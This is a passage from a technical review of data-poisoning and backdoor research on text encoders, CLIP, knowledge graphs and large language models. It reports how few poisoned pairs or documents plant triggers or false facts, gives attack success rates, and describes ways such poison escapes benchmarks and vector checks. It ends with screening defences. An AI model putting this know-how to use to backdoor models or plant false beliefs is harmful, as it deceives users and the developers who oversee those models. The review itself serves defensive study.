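where σ is the same function as in skip-gram. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g = τ ln(n/m)

The largest gap possible in this layout is √2, or about 1.41, so if the formula gives a larger number, the gap stays at 1.41. The table shows where "garden hose" ends up at two temperatures.

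| False pairs out of 100 | Cosine with "tax refund", τ = 0.05 | Cosine with "tax refund", τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 0.58 | −0.71 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At the lower temperature, one false pair is enough to bring the phrases together. With the gap at 1.41, the loss on that pair would be about 28, while the loss on each of the 99 genuine pairs would be almost zero. The encoder can remove most of the false pair's loss by narrowing the gap, which adds little to the loss on the genuine pairs. At the higher temperature, the false pair's loss is only about 3, too little to outweigh the genuine pairs.

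The effect depends on the logarithm of the ratio of genuine to false pairs, much as GloVe and skip-gram depend on the logarithms of counts, so each additional false pair again has less effect than the last. Rare phrases are again the most vulnerable. "Lawn sprinkler" remains the closer phrase until there are as many false pairs as genuine ones, so "tax refund" becomes a near neighbour well before it could become the nearest.

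A real encoder can't place one phrase's vector so freely, because all phrases share the encoder's weights. Real batches also contain many other texts, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The example shows why a few false pairs can matter, but we can't use it to predict how many an attacker would need.

### Image–text models: three false captions in three million

The best measurements of how few false image-caption pairs are enough to poison a model come from CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes how CLIP scales all vectors to length 1 and uses the InfoNCE loss to move each picture's vector towards its caption's vector. To label a new picture, a program compares the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase. If false captions in the training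 data cause a wrong label, the phrase for that label is a planted neighbour of the picture.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, paired a picture with captions about something unrelated and added the pairs to 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With three false pairs, the trained model assigned the picture the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible labels, about 40% of the time. With 15 false pairs among 15 million pictures, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned models labelled other pictures about as accurately as models trained on clean data.

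They also planted a trigger, a small checkerboard patch that could be added to any picture. With 300 patched pictures in the training data (0.01% of the total), the attack succeeded about half the time. Pairs of patched pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, whatever they showed, while pairs of ordinary pictures typically scored about 0.1.

When a model trains on a false image-caption pair, it can reduce the loss by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the picture's. Moving one vector is easier for the model than moving many, so Carlini and Terzis, who wanted to move the picture's vector, paired the picture with many different captions. Text encoders probably behave similarly, moving the vector of a phrase that recurs across many false pairs rather than the vectors of its partners. A phrase with many unrelated partners is therefore worth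 investigating.

A larger dataset gave little protection. With 300 patched pictures, the attack worked about as well on 3 million pairs as on 50,000. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset passed a million pairs. Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked consistently on one with 30 million. BERT, the starting point for many sentence encoders, is larger still, with 110 million, but results for image encoders may not carry over to text.

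*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) finds that models learn genuine picture-caption pairs faster than false ones, which limits such attacks. Genuine pairs in one category, such as dogs, resemble each other, so they push the model in similar directions. The rest of the data doesn't reinforce false pairs in this way. The paper's method uses this difference to break the link between a poisoned picture and its caption.

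Carlini and Terzis confirmed that attacks on the text encoder also work, but gave no figures. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) focuses on images because most known triggers are visual and images in web-scale datasets are generally more practical to poison than text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studies attacks through CLIP's text side.

### Sentence encoders that the attacker trains

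In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) poisoned a text encoder with an attack they call BadCSE. The attacker downloads a clean BERT model and gives it contrastive training that improves its sentence vectors but also adds a hidden flaw. Other people then download the improved encoder.

A trigger, which is a rare string such as "cf", activates the flaw. In the targeted version, the attacker inserts the trigger into ordinary sentences and pairs each one with the same unrelated sentence, a line of praise for a documentary. The encoder learns to give any sentence containing the trigger a vector close to that line's vector. Poisoned examples made up about 10% of the training data, which was 27,560 examples when the encoder was trained on labelled data and 100,000 when it was trained on unlabelled sentences from Wikipedia.

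With labelled data, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.7% on two similarity tests. This is probably an average similarity rather than a share of sentences. They define the measure once as the similarity between the triggered sentence and the target, and once as a rank correlation with identical scores, which can't be calculated. Either way, the triggered sentences ended up very close to the target.

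In the other version, the encoder learns to give a triggered sentence the exact opposite of its correct vector. On one test, the correlation between the encoder's similarity scores and human ratings went from 0.86 to −0.82 when the trigger was present, so sentences that people considered similar now had vectors that were far apart. On clean sentences, the poisoned encoder's correlation was 0.862, compared with 0.863 for a clean encoder trained the same way, so a standard accuracy test would miss the flaw.

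The opposite-vector attack requires control of the training program, because the attacker reverses vectors during training. The targeted attack appears to need only false pairs, so it could in principle work as data poisoning. But Chen and colleagues found it worked relatively poorly when they poisoned less than 10% of the data. An attacker who runs the training can easily poison that much, but someone posting text on public websites can't.

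Suri and colleagues attacked a more recent encoder and tested it on search. They started from bge-large-en-v1.5, a public model that ranked 57th of 208 for retrieval on MTEB, a widely used leaderboard for text embeddings. In one attack, they tried to make any query mentioning Amazon return documents with a negative tone. In the other, they tried to make documents containing a chosen web address rank higher, whatever the query.

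Each training example combined a query, a document to bring closer to it and several to push away from it. The researchers generated 750 examples for the Amazon attack and 2,000 for the web-address attack, and held back a fifth of each for testing. They then searched a collection of about 150,000 ordinary documents, plus some that fitted the attacker's aim and some relevant ones that didn't. An attack counted as successful only if the top result fitted the aim.

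| Attack | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning | Leaderboard rank after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative documents for "Amazon" | 18.2% | 97.7% | 26 |
| Documents with a chosen web address | 18.5% | 93.5% | 34 |

The poisoned encoders rose in the rankings because Suri and colleagues also trained them on the leaderboard's public test data. They calculated the ranks themselves and did not submit the models. A high rank is therefore no evidence that an encoder is safe, and a team choosing one should pay more attention to who published it. Modified versions of other people's models made up only about 3% of downloads in the category that includes text encoders, but that was 1.2 million in a month.

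### Can an outsider do the same by adding text?

In 2025, Suri and colleagues described what they believed was the first poisoning attack on text-embedding models. Their attacker controlled the whole training run. There appears to be no published test of how many false pairs an outsider would need to move a chosen phrase's vector in a text encoder that someone else trains.

The closest recent evidence concerns images. In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on image encoders in which the attacker could only add training images. Many worked less well than the original results had suggested. One depended heavily on both the dataset and the training method, and two required the attacker to know what task the encoder would later be used for. Two others stayed effective across datasets and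 methods.

Even when an attack rarely caused the intended error, pictures with the trigger still clustered together regardless of what they showed. An attack with a low success rate can therefore still distort the vectors. Dai and colleagues propose using this clustering as a watermark, so that a dataset's owner can detect whether someone trained an encoder on it.

These image encoders learn from two altered copies of the same picture, so an attacker can't choose the pairs. Dai and colleagues left out image–text training because false captions make it easier to poison. Text encoders can resemble either case. If an encoder learns by comparing a sentence with itself, as in one of the methods that Chen and colleagues used, an outsider can't choose the pairs. But if the training program takes adjacent sentences, or questions and answers, from web pages, anyone who writes a page can supply both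 halves of a pair.

An assessor should therefore ask where an encoder's training pairs came from. Judging from how the training works, pairs from edited sources or labelled by paid staff are harder to poison than pairs a program extracts from forums, but nobody has published a comparison.

### From medical abstracts to drug rankings

*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) traced how fake research abstracts affect a ranking of drugs for a disease. The study used a knowledge graph built from 3,818,528 papers, with 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes as its nodes. Scientists use such graphs to find existing drugs that might treat a disease.

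To build the graph, software marks the drugs, genes and diseases named in each abstract. For each pair of names in a sentence, a parser finds the shortest grammatical path between them, and a lookup table converts that path into a type of relation, such as "treatment". Each pair then gets one link in the graph, labelled with the relation found most often across sentences.

An embedding program then learns a vector for every node and every type of relation. One of the three methods tested, DistMult, scores a possible link between nodes u and v with relation r as

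score = Σ uₖ rₖ vₖ

where the sum runs over the entries of the three vectors. Training raises the scores of links in the graph and lowers those of other links, using a loss of the same form as InfoNCE. To rank drugs for a disease, the program scores a "treatment" link between the disease and each drug, then sorts the scores.

Yang and colleagues first tested the graph without text, by adding one false link between a drug and a disease. The table shows the share of drugs that ranked at the top for the chosen disease.

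| Position of the drug | Before | After one false link |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Top ten | 1.9% | 64.3% |

Next, they tested whether text could create such links. They took 2,000 drug–disease pairs with no link in the graph and put each pair of names into a real abstract in place of the original drug and disease. All four extraction programs they tried accepted at least 30% of the pairs as related. The programs still accepted at least 20% after 60% of the words were randomly replaced.

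For the full attack, a language model wrote one abstract for each drug–disease pair, and the researchers rebuilt the graph with that abstract included. They tested 400 pairs, matching each of 80 of the most frequently mentioned drugs with five random diseases. Adding one abstract per pair moved 71.3% of pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. This figure appears to include only drugs that started in the top 1,000, so it isn't directly comparable with the 64.3% above.

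The planted abstract doesn't have to state that the drug treats the disease. In one example, the aim was to promote pregabalin for pterygia, which are growths on the eye, but the false link connected pregabalin to the gene for elastin. Shared connections can bring two nodes closer without a direct link, as with second-order proximity between words. A search for papers that name both the drug and the disease could therefore miss the planted abstract.

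One abstract can have so much effect because this graph does not record how many papers support a link. A thousand papers on the same treatment produce one link, as does a single fake paper about a new treatment. GloVe, by contrast, counts every repetition. A node in the graph has about ten links on average, so a false link can be a tenth of the evidence about a disease. Storing the number of supporting papers with each link would let a team give less weight to links that rest on one paper, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

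Rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from bioRxiv, a preprint server where papers appear without peer review, was generally more vulnerable than one of the same size built from reviewed papers. Larger graphs with more types of node were less vulnerable.

A filter that removed implausible links reduced the effect at its strictest setting, but it also discarded many genuine links and made the rankings worse. When GPT-4 judged the abstracts instead, 78.2% of the fake ones passed even a strict threshold.

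The experiment was a simulation, and it measured rankings rather than which drugs anyone chose. Still, Yang and colleagues name companies that use similar graphs in drug discovery. Medical language models also learn from public text, and *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* tests an attack on their training data.

### How poison spreads to nearby concepts

A network that takes vectors as input, such as an encoder, tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Poison aimed at one concept can therefore affect others that the attacker never mentioned.

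Shan, Ding and colleagues (*Nightshade*, 2023) measured this in programs that generate pictures from text. Nightshade is a tool for artists who want to discourage AI companies from using their work without permission. It alters a picture so that the result looks normal to people, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of something else. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

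The researchers poisoned one concept at a time in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, then asked it for pictures of other concepts. They grouped those other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in text-embedding space, where a smaller distance means a closer meaning. The percentages show how often a classifier found that the picture did not match the request.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
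|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The poison had no visible effect on concepts more than 9 units away, since clean generators also fail this test up to 8% of the time. It badly damaged closer ones. With 300 poisoned pictures, about 18 neighbouring concepts failed almost as often as the target. The neighbours of "dog", for example, include "puppy" and "husky".

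Poisoning one concept also affected some concepts that were far from the poisoned one in text-embedding space. For example, poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures of dragons and pictures in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. These concepts often occur together, so you can't identify every concept at risk from the distance between vectors alone. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, its pictures got worse even for requests unrelated to any of them.

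The amount of poison needed rose in proportion to the amount of genuine data about a concept and closely related concepts, and averaged about 2% of that data. This can be a small amount even in a huge dataset. In a set of 600 million captioned pictures, over 92% of nouns each appeared in the captions of less than 0.04% of the pictures.

Shan and colleagues used the distance between text embeddings to measure how closely phrases were related. The internal change they illustrate is in the layers that connect words to parts of the picture, so the experiment doesn't show that the text vectors themselves moved. The result is still useful to defenders because poison that mentions only one phrase can make a system go wrong on a whole neighbourhood of related phrases.

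Suri and colleagues noticed the same tendency in text. An encoder trained to return negative documents for Amazon might do so for eBay too, so they added examples in which eBay queries kept their normal results. An attacker who trains the encoder can therefore limit the spread. An outsider who plants text could try this too, but would have to get the extra examples into the training set.

### Editing one vector directly

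An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its word vectors directly, without poisoning any text. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* demonstrates this with BERT classifiers, such as one that decides whether a film review is positive. The attacker picks a rare string and adjusts only that string's input vector until any sentence containing it gets the label the attacker wants.

The attack also works when the adjustment uses general sentences from Wikipedia instead of film reviews. It then succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of test reviews in three datasets. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 0.03 percentage points, because the model processes a sentence without the string exactly as before. When the researchers instead retrained the whole model on the same Wikipedia sentences, accuracy on one dataset fell from 92.6% to 62.4%.

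The attack also keeps the vector's length unchanged, so a search for unusually long vectors wouldn't find it. Listing the vector's nearest neighbours might not help either, because the attacker chooses the vector for its effect on the classifier, and it doesn't have to lie close to any real word. The paper suggests inserting each rare word into a small set of clean sentences and checking whether the classifier then gives them all the same label.

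The attack still succeeded at least 98% of the time after the user trained the model further with three passes over clean reviews. The rare string did not occur in those reviews, so its vector did not change.

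## Whether poisoned text links unrelated concepts inside large language models

A large language model also starts with one fixed vector per token, but it computes many more vectors before it produces any text. Planted text could change any of them, so a false link might not appear in a list of nearest neighbours but still show up in the model's answers. Researchers have repeatedly shown that poisoned text changes what language models write, but they have hardly tested whether it makes unrelated concepts neighbours inside the model.

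### Where a planted link could form

A language model first looks up an input vector for each token. These vectors form a table like GloVe's, although the model learns them along with all its other parameters. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and each layer computes a new contextual vector for every token. At the end, the model compares the last token's vector h with an output vector u for each token in the vocabulary and converts the dot products into probabilities:

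p(next token is y) = e^(h · u_y) / Σ e^(h · u_z)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When we compare two candidate tokens y and z, the sum cancels:

ln( p(y) / p(z) ) = h · (u_y − u_z)

Training on text planted to link "aspirin" with "violin" could move the two words' input vectors together, as it would in GloVe. It could also leave the input vectors unchanged and make the words' contextual vectors similar in a later layer. Or it could change only h in certain sentences about aspirin, so that the model writes "violin" more often while a neighbour list of the input vectors looks normal.

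GloVe gives a new drug name its own vector, and such vectors are the easiest for planted text to move. But a language model usually splits a new name into several tokens that also occur in other words, so a planted link for the whole name would have to form mostly in the model's layers rather than in its token embeddings.

### Early attacks on "James Bond"

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, trained a RoBERTa classifier on 67,439 labelled examples from film reviews plus 50 poisoned examples. None of the 50 contained any token of the title "James Bond: No Time to Die", but the classifier still labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When the 50 examples did contain the title, the classifier labelled all the negative sentences about the film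 as positive.

The same method worked less well on a language model. After training on 150 examples that never mentioned "Apple iPhone", the model continued that phrase with something negative nearly 20% of the time. A German–English translator trained on up to 150 examples translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" in over 40% of tests, though these examples could contain the word "coffee".

Wallace and colleagues also examined whether the poison worked because its sentence vectors lay close to those of sentences about the film. In an unpoisoned model, many of the poison examples lay farther from the film sentences than ordinary training examples did, so closeness can't be the only explanation. After poisoned training, some of the poison examples did lie close to the film sentences. The comparison used a two-dimensional plot of 10 poison examples and 20 film sentences, so it gives only a rough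 picture.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) attacked the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions. They put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into a training set of about 5,000. The poisoned examples were texts that mentioned "James Bond" and were wrongly labelled positive. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters then labelled nearly all negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" as positive, across 13 tasks absent from the training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. Wan and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, and they linked a name to a judgement rather than linking two concepts.

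### False beliefs planted during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from web pages, books and other text. Later stages turn it into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether poison from pretraining survives those stages. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned.

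Three of their four attacks used a trigger. The fourth planted conversations that always favoured one side of a comparison, across 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. For example, they favoured HP over Epson printers, or Mont Blanc over Mount Everest as the taller mountain. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls such attacks "semantic poisoning". They change how a model treats a subject for every user.

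Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by asking new questions about each pair and comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. After training for helpfulness and safety, the poisoned models still favoured the answer that matched the planted text more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The largest model also wrote that Texas has a slightly smaller area than California.

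The attack used a lot of poisoned text. If all 100 pairs shared the 100 million poisoned tokens, each pair had about a million, probably far more than the genuine text comparing the same two things. Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts only for a trigger that produces gibberish, where 0.001% was enough. Changing a belief could take much more or much less. As in the test by Graf and colleagues, the two products were natural rivals, so the poisoned text only had to change which of two neighbours the model preferred.

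Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false articles about chosen medical concepts and left other concepts alone as controls. They trained one clean model and six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The models then wrote passages from openings such as a concept's name followed by "risks" or "treatment", and reviewers judged hundreds of these passages without knowing which model had written them. The poisoned models produced harmful passages more often than the clean model. In a further test, harmful passages increased even when false text made up only 0.001% of the training tokens.

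*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of medical uses, points out that poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, so a good score doesn't rule out poisoning. Counting harmful passages doesn't reveal which false links the model learned. A passage might be harmful because the model associates a vaccine with an invented side effect, or because it has learned to play down risks in general.

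### Why a larger model may not need more poison

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a fixed number of poisoned documents plants a trigger in larger models about as well as in smaller ones, even though larger models usually train on more text. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then random tokens.

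Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability. It rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 means the text is noticeably broken. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that switches a model's output from English to German, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this trigger.

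These results don't show that 250 documents could link two established concepts. A trigger string has little or no normal use, so clean documents don't contradict the poisoned ones, however many there are. A concept such as aspirin appears in more clean documents as the training set grows, and those compete with the poisoned ones. A new product name is more like a trigger because almost no clean text mentions it. The finding is therefore more worrying for new names than for common words, although Souly and colleagues tested neither.

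### Following a false fact through the layers

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tracked planted falsehoods inside Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models further on statements about 52 items, such as which animal runs fastest (cheetah or tiger) and which city is the capital of France (Paris or Marseille). In separate runs, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false.

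To see how an answer develops, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the vector h from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The score is h · (u_correct − u_wrong), using the first token of each answer. By the formula given earlier, this is the logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the wrong answer's. A negative score means the wrong answer is more likely.

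| False share of the statements | Planted answers in the model's output | Average score in the late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | about −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | about −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | about −7.3 |

A score of −7.3 means the wrong answer is about 1,500 times as likely as the right one. According to the paper's abstract, more than 55% of answers changed at every poisoning level between 50% and 100%, but the detailed results support that figure only at levels of 90% and above.

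On average, the score turned negative in layers 25 to 36, at the end of the network. The model's preference turned wrong as early as layer 9 on a question about zebras and okapis, but stayed right until layer 26 on the cheetah question. Churina and colleagues also copied vectors from a clean model into a poisoned one, layer by layer. This restored the right preference in up to 56.8% of cases, and the late layers again mattered most.

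The evidence that the false facts are stored in the late layers is weak. By those layers, the clean model has nearly finished computing its answer, so copying its vector into the poisoned model will help no matter where the poisoned model learned the falsehood. The logit lens also works best near the end, because early vectors are not yet in the form that the output step requires. Churina and colleagues interpret the copying test as evidence about where the model expresses a false answer, and don't claim that other parts of the model play no role.

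*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false biomedical facts in a model by changing just 1.1% of its weights, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks. However, the attacker edited the weights directly, and training on poisoned text might change more of them.

When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the share of right answers also fell, but the models gave an unclear answer more often than the planted one. If training had simply merged two concepts, we would expect the planted answer to appear in both languages, so some of what the models learned was probably tied to the English wording.

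The training text contained only statements about the tested facts, so these percentages are shares of the text about each fact, not of a normal training set. A poisoned model could at first justify a false answer in fluent sentences, but under the heaviest training its justifications broke down into repeated fragments. The wrong answers also had to be plausible, so the experiment paired things that were already related.

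### When a false answer does not lead to a false decision

A model that gives the planted answer to one question may not use it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this with a guessing game. They trained eight models on statements that gave certain countries a false capital, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements per country. As a control, they trained copies of the models on the same text with the true capitals.

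Each game has eight cards with city names. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of the cards. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The arrows in the table point from the copy trained on true statements to the one trained on false ones.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game picks the false capital | Game picks the true capital |
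|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

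All eight models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but in the game their yes-or-no answers mostly led to the true one. If training had put Berlin in Paris's place next to France, those answers should have changed too. The models seem to have learned mainly how to complete a particular kind of sentence.

Part of the gap arises because the game's rule can correct one wrong answer. But single answers also changed less than expected from the direct test. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the poisoned version of the smallest model favoured the answer for the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean versions.

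Poisoning affected some facts that still passed the direct test. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still scored the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one. On average, the true capital's lead in log probability had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. A test that records only which answer scores higher would miss almost all of this change.

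Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, mixed into other text, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

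The poisoned models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. Only seven repeated the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half the false accounts.

A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages about "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. No answers made such claims when the passages described criminal charges instead, even with the number given as 183. The link between the fires and the arrests therefore came mostly from the wording rather than the number. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to planting an association between two topics, although fires and arson were already related.

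### Clean text can strengthen a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a large amount of clean text strengthened the poison instead of diluting it. They told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but earlier work had shown that such lists can pass a habit from one copy of a model to another.

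A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy gave 72% of its answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael and none when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

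The explanation lies in what the model can tell apart. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with a request for numbers, so training can attribute the German habit to either one. The request is the more prominent feature, so training attributes the habit to that, and ordinary conversation is unaffected. The clean lists contain the same kind of request without the habit, which leaves only the name to account for it. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the habit that the name passes on is

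L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the habit to the request and to the name, respectively. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples added | Same task (q = 1) | Unrelated text (q = 0) |
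|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

As the formula predicts, the type of clean text mattered in the experiments. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The effect also appeared in a test that used bird names instead of number lists. The poison was 600 examples in which the answer was one of 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book. Qwen3-8B then took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised this to 71.9%.

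The link between the name "Michael" and the German language is a good example of a link between unrelated things, but Clarke and colleagues showed it only in the model's behaviour and did not measure any vectors. Michael is a very common name, and the ordinary text about people called Michael in pretraining did not prevent the link from forming later.

These results come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, and the two language models were small. Extra clean text weakened the effect again when poison was so rare that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. Poison in pretraining data is usually much sparser than that. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so the danger is clearest for teams that fine-tune a model on text from outsiders. Such a team can't establish that a suspicious subset is harmless by training a model on that subset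 alone.

### Do the results for static embeddings carry over?

Schuster and colleagues showed in 2020 that planted co-occurrences make unrelated words neighbours in static embeddings. One view is that much the same should happen in language models, because they too learn from which words appear together, and nothing in their training checks whether a sentence is true. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces the arrangement of concepts in these models to co-occurrence statistics.

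The studies of Zhang, Churina and Tian and their co-authors fit this view, because in each of them plain false text changed a model's answers without a trigger. The bushfire experiment fits it best, because the false association appeared in answers to prompts that did not mention it. Poisoned text about one subject can also change a model's answers about another that has little in common with it. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) changed a model's recommendations about online privacy by altering the worked reasoning in training examples about subjects such as organic chemistry.

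The opposing view is that common concepts are safe because they appear in so much correct text and because a language model's output depends on context. A model can learn to end a certain kind of sentence with "Berlin" without changing everything else it has learned about France. The guessing game supports this view, since false training affected decisions much less than it affected direct answers. So does the low rate of planted answers in *Layer of Truth* when only a tenth of the statements were false.

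But correct text doesn't always protect a concept. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on almost 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the planted facts still had an effect, although they contradicted common knowledge. Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts changed more than specialised ones, the opposite of what this view predicts. This is weak evidence, because their experiment wasn't designed to compare common and rare facts.

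These findings are easier to reconcile if we compare the amount of poison with the amount of genuine text about the same association, rather than with the whole training set. In *Layer of Truth*, false statements had little effect when true ones outnumbered them nine to one, and a large effect when the ratio was reversed. Zhang and colleagues' poison was a tiny share of the training data, but it probably outweighed the genuine comparisons of the same pairs. By this measure, well-documented facts are fairly safe from poisoning, while new names are vulnerable, as in static embeddings. But fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can override what a model learned earlier, as it did in the bushfire and number-list experiments.

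These studies don't show how hard it would be to bring "aspirin" close to "violin". The pretraining experiments planted links between things that were already related, and none of the studies measured the cosine similarity or neighbour rank of two concepts before and after poisoning. Those measurements matter to teams that build embeddings from language models, as the StaRSE team did. If a false link forms only in the later layers, vectors extracted from the input embedding table may not contain it, but a sentence encoder built on the whole model could still pick it up.

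## Screening text before training

Teams that screen text for poison before training usually start with checks that need little compute, such as limits on sources, duplicate removal and word counts, and run checks that need a language model only on the text that remains. Most screens also discard good text. This does additional harm to word vectors, because the discarded sentences include genuine contexts that would have outweighed the poison.

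### Limits on sources

Graf and colleagues, who measured how often planted comments get through web filters, suggest removing comments before converting a page to plain text, or at least filtering them separately from the article. They also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added comments. They tested none of these measures. Removing comments should stop nearly all the poison they studied, but it could make the vectors for slang and new product names less accurate, since comments and forum posts may supply most of the genuine contexts for these words.

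Blocking known addresses takes almost no effort. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced tools that serve junk or faulty text to AI crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from three addresses in Common Crawl's monthly crawls from January to June 2026, including 14 from Poison Fountain. They also found one page from another tool, Nepenthes, in the released training set FineWeb. Reddit users had disclosed all three addresses, so a team could have blocked them without examining the text. But website owners who join Poison Fountain serve its output from their own domains, and they may never announce it.

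Screening could limit the share of a word's appearances that come from any one site or account. With a limit of 5%, one site could supply at most five appearances of a word that appears 100 times. This makes more sense than limiting each source's share of the whole corpus, which would miss most attacks on rare words. Nobody appears to have tested a per-word limit, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who posts on thousands of sites.

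### Removing duplicates

Exact matching finds documents with identical text. To find near-copies, a program splits each document into overlapping runs of words and compares the two sets of runs, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

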